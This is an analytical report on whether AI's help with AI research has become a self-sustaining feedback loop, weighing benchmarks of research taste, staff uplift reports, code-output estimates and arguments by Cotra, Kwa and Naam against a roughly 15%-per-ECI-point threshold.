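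The strongest public evidence that AI can improve research judgement comes from *TasteVal*, a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5.5 used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts. The best models' efficiency now doubles every three months (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), whereas Jaffe and Sherburn found that it doubled about every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025. This acceleration came shortly after progress at Anthropic sped up. A run with Opus 5.5 costs about a thirtieth as much as one with a human expert.

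But *TasteVal* gives every participant the problem to work on, and choosing a good problem is a large part of research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals on which experienced researchers had strong opinions. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and another human researcher would agree about 77% of the time.

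*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the earlier step of coming up with proposals. Six language models read the research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on specific approaches. Both tests treat human choices as the right answer, so a model with a better but unusual idea would lose points. Still, they give some reason to expect that AI will speed up experiments before it speeds up the choice of research directions.

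### The 15% threshold

None of these figures answers the main question, which is whether the feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating without help from outside the loop. Cunningham and colleagues try to answer it with a rough calibration. Acceleration requires the returns to research (r), multiplied by the two elasticities that link efficiency to capability and capability to research effort, to exceed 1. They set r at 1. An e-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 ECI points, so on their exponential scale the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency is 6.5. The condition becomes:

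1 × 6.5 × (elasticity of research effort to capability) > 1

The last term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point must add more than about 15% to research effort. One point requires about 15% more efficiency, and with r at 1, that makes the next improvement about 15% harder to find. Research effort then has to grow by about 15% just to keep the growth rate constant.

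Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with what engineers reported about AI's help. After coding agents launched, models gained about 16 ECI points while research labour became about four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point ((ln 4)/16 ≈ 0.09). At that rate, the loop has a strength of about 0.56, well below 1. They conclude that acceleration was not yet self-sustaining, but they see evidence that each point's effect has been growing.

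By autumn 2026, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a twelvefold uplift. Taken at face value, this would meet the threshold if they had gained it over at most about 16 points (6.5 × ln 12 ≈ 16).

That is unlikely if the two reports are comparable. The fourfold gain took 16 points, and the twelvefold gain came later, with better models, so it must have taken more than 16 points from the same start.

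The average since the launch of coding agents could hide a recent change. To meet the threshold over the latest period alone, uplift must have risen from fourfold to twelvefold while Anthropic's models gained no more than about 7 points (6.5 × ln 3). At 1.9 times the old pace of 13 to 16 points a year, they would gain 7 points in about three months. But an Anthropic survey found the fourfold uplift in March 2026, so the rise to twelvefold may have taken about seven months. Uplift would then have grown by 6% to 8% per point, about half of what the threshold requires. This calculation is very rough, because the informal reports and the survey may not have measured the same thing, but it does not suggest that the loop had become self-sustaining by the autumn.

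### Why reported uplift is an upper bound

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial by METR, software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Some of them were new to the tools, so the error may be smaller now. But METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's staff surveys and found the results were weak evidence because of the small sample, the wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

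Speedups can also overstate how much more valuable the work becomes. In a survey by METR (2026), participants typically reported that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. For example, a researcher may use an AI agent to make a polished chart in ten minutes. Without the agent, the chart would have taken a day, and nobody would have thought it worth the time.

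A fourfold uplift is a very strong claim if it covers the whole job. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research interprets it to mean that AI helps the company as much as letting every technical employee do four hours of work, including thinking and meetings, in each hour. Economists of AI research call this *serial* uplift, as opposed to the benefit of hiring four times as many people. Redwood considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had reached that level.

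Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all agree with the analysis, avoids self-reports by starting from the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic itself says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time on coding, and AI helped with nothing else, a simple formula gives:

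uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The uplift stays between 2.7 and 3 whether extra code is a poor or a good substitute for other research work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers should spend less time coding, so AI must have sped up coding about 23-fold for them to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they should spend more time coding, and a speed-up of less than fivefold would be enough.

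The quality of the code is a bigger uncertainty. Developers in METR's trial wrote about 1.8 times as much code with AI as without it, though the range was wide. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but the estimate would be between 1.8 and 2.1 if much of that extra code was padding and AI helps most with unimportant code. The simple estimate rises to 3.2 if AI also makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast.

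Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour, so even a correct figure for labour would overstate the growth in total research effort. Kwa cites a formula from Greenblatt in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45. Under this formula, doubling the pace of research with compute fixed takes a 3.5-fold uplift in labour. The table applies the formula to three estimates of the uplift. The last column gives the largest rise in the ECI that could have accompanied the uplift if the loop is self-sustaining and r is 1.

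| Evidence | Uplift in labour | Rise in total research effort | Largest ECI gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa, from code output | 2.5 times | 1.7 times | 3.3 points |
| Anthropic survey, March 2026 | 4 times | 2.1 times | 5.0 points |
| Staff reports, autumn 2026 | 12 times | 3.9 times | 8.9 points |

Since coding agents appeared, models have gained far more points than the last column allows, so all three estimates fall short.

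These corrections put an upper limit on how strongly research effort responds to capability, but not on the strength of the whole loop, because r may be higher than 1. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is about 2.1, and each ECI point needs to add only about 7% to research effort to meet the threshold. The fourfold uplift over 16 points would then meet it before correction, at 9% per point, but not after correction, at about 5%. The corrected twelvefold uplift would meet it if staff had gained it over about 19 points or fewer, which is possible. The calibration therefore suggests that the loop is still too weak, but a plausible change in one input could reverse that conclusion.

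### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the opposite direction. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. Instead of asking researchers how much AI helps them, she starts from the doubled pace of progress and infers how large the help must be:

1. Capability at Anthropic is improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.
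2. Training compute is not growing faster, so better methods must account for the difference. They must therefore be improving two to three times as fast.
3. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiment compute. If the two are equally important and compute is on its old path, the uplift in labour must be the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
4. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift must keep growing to maintain the new pace. After several months, it may need to be about ten times.

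A tenfold uplift would mean that every researcher at Anthropic does ten days' work in one day. Cotra stresses that the tenfold figure is very uncertain, but notes that it agrees well with the twelvefold uplift that staff report.

The first step depends on accepting METR's figure. With the lower estimate of 1.4, the later steps would lead to a much smaller uplift.

The arithmetic in the second step is sound, but the result depends on how fast training compute grows. Suppose the ECI used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises 1.9 times as fast. Methods must then be improving about 3.3 times as fast as before if training compute grows fourfold a year, or 2.3 times as fast if it only doubles. The second case fits better with the statement by Anthropic's Jared Kaplan that better algorithms have dominated recent progress.

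The third step depends on how well labour can substitute for compute, which is disputed. If labour is a poorer substitute than Cotra assumes, with ρ = −0.4 in the CES formula, making research three times as fast takes 22 times as much labour instead of nine. If it is a better substitute, it takes less than nine times as much. AI can also help researchers learn more from each experiment, so a doubled pace does not have to come from faster labour alone. If the 2.3-fold advantage on *TasteVal* carried over to Anthropic's research as a whole, the required uplift in labour would fall from 4–9 times to about 1.7–3.9 times. That is probably too optimistic, because the tasks in *TasteVal* are small and human researchers still choose most of the problems.

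The size of the effect in the fourth step depends on r. Suppose efficiency used to triple every year and has now grown 2.5 times as fast for six months. The required uplift in labour starts at about 6 times (2.5²). After six months it has risen to about 11 times if r is 3, which is close to Cotra's figure, or to about 33 times if r is 1, which is far more than even the staff claim. So if the pace has really doubled and labour and compute matter equally, either r is well above 1 or AI is helping in ways that don't count as labour.

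The agreement with staff reports is weaker support than it seems, because those reports have the same problems as earlier ones. It is also hard to reconcile with Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 for the second quarter of 2026. Real growth in the months between and help with work other than coding could each explain part of the gap.

If Cotra's inference is correct, the loop would be close to the threshold. With r at 3, each ECI point needs to add only about 5% to research effort to meet it. Under her assumptions, an elevenfold uplift in labour raises total effort about 3.3-fold, which would meet the threshold if the models gained about 23 points or fewer over the same period. At METR's pace, Anthropic's models gained perhaps 25 to 30 points in the year to October. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the uplift came before that year, so the result could fall on either side of the threshold.

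Cotra also argues that acceleration could compound as better models speed up researchers more and more. She calls the resulting projection of superintelligence within a year naive. The projection depends on AI's help growing faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, and a year of doubled progress cannot establish that it will.

### Naam's case for a weak loop

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam uses the same kind of model but reaches a very different conclusion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects extremely rapid progress compared with almost any other technology. But he estimates that this feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

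AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, but he considers real research much harder. He also thinks returns diminish sharply, so the large gains in code or test scores that companies publish bring much smaller gains in actual progress. Companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace, and ideas become harder to find. Better AI may therefore be necessary just to prevent a slowdown, as Google's figures also suggest.

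Naam's estimate that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak is close to what Kwa's central estimate implies. With the threshold at 15% per ECI point, Naam's estimate means that each point adds 1.5% to 3% to research effort. Over 16 points, total effort would rise 1.3- to 1.6-fold, compared with 1.7-fold under Kwa's central estimate. The survey's fourfold uplift, corrected in the same way, implies that the loop is about three times too weak. Most of the gap between Naam's estimate and that of Cunningham and colleagues could therefore come from how they treat labour uplift.

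His figure also depends on r. If r is 3 instead of 1, a loop that looked 5 times too weak is only about 1.7 times too weak. Naam says that better data are needed and that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

Naam also argued, on 27 September 2026, that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's assessment, less than six weeks later, is good evidence of an acceleration at one leading company. But it does not refute his main claim, because even a weak loop can speed up progress.

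### How to recognise self-sustaining acceleration

A useful new tool speeds up a company's research, but if the tool stays the same, progress slows again as ideas become harder to find. With staff and compute fixed, acceleration is self-sustaining only if each improvement in the tool speeds up research by more than enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

The made-up example below shows how three different patterns can produce METR's result. Each number is the pace of progress relative to the pace before October 2025.

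| Months after October 2025 | One-time step | Fading burst | Rising pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 6–12 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 12–18 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 18–24 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 5.4 |

The average over the first year is 1.9 in all three cases, so comparing the averages before and after October 2025 cannot distinguish them. Averages over shorter periods could, but each would include fewer models, so one strong or weak release could hide the trend.

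A rising pace of progress would still not be enough to show a self-sustaining loop, because companies keep adding resources. Kwa calculates that tripling compute every year alone raises research input by about 1.6 times a year. Companies also spend more on running agents. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but a self-sustaining loop must keep accelerating even when experiment compute, inference compute and human labour also stop growing.

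A company could test directly whether the feedback loop is strong enough to make AI progress accelerate by giving a research team a fixed number of people and chips, then replacing its AI models with each new generation. If the team's first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes six months, the second five and the third four, better AI is more than making up for new ideas getting harder to find, at least over that range. If the doublings take six, seven and eight months, the loop is too weak, even if each doubling would have taken twice as long without AI. The team would have to use models that benefited only from its own improvements, because otherwise progress elsewhere in the company would affect the result.

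Companies could get a less certain answer from records they already have, by checking whether efficiency growth has sped up more than the growth in staff and compute can explain. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic did not allow METR to publish them.
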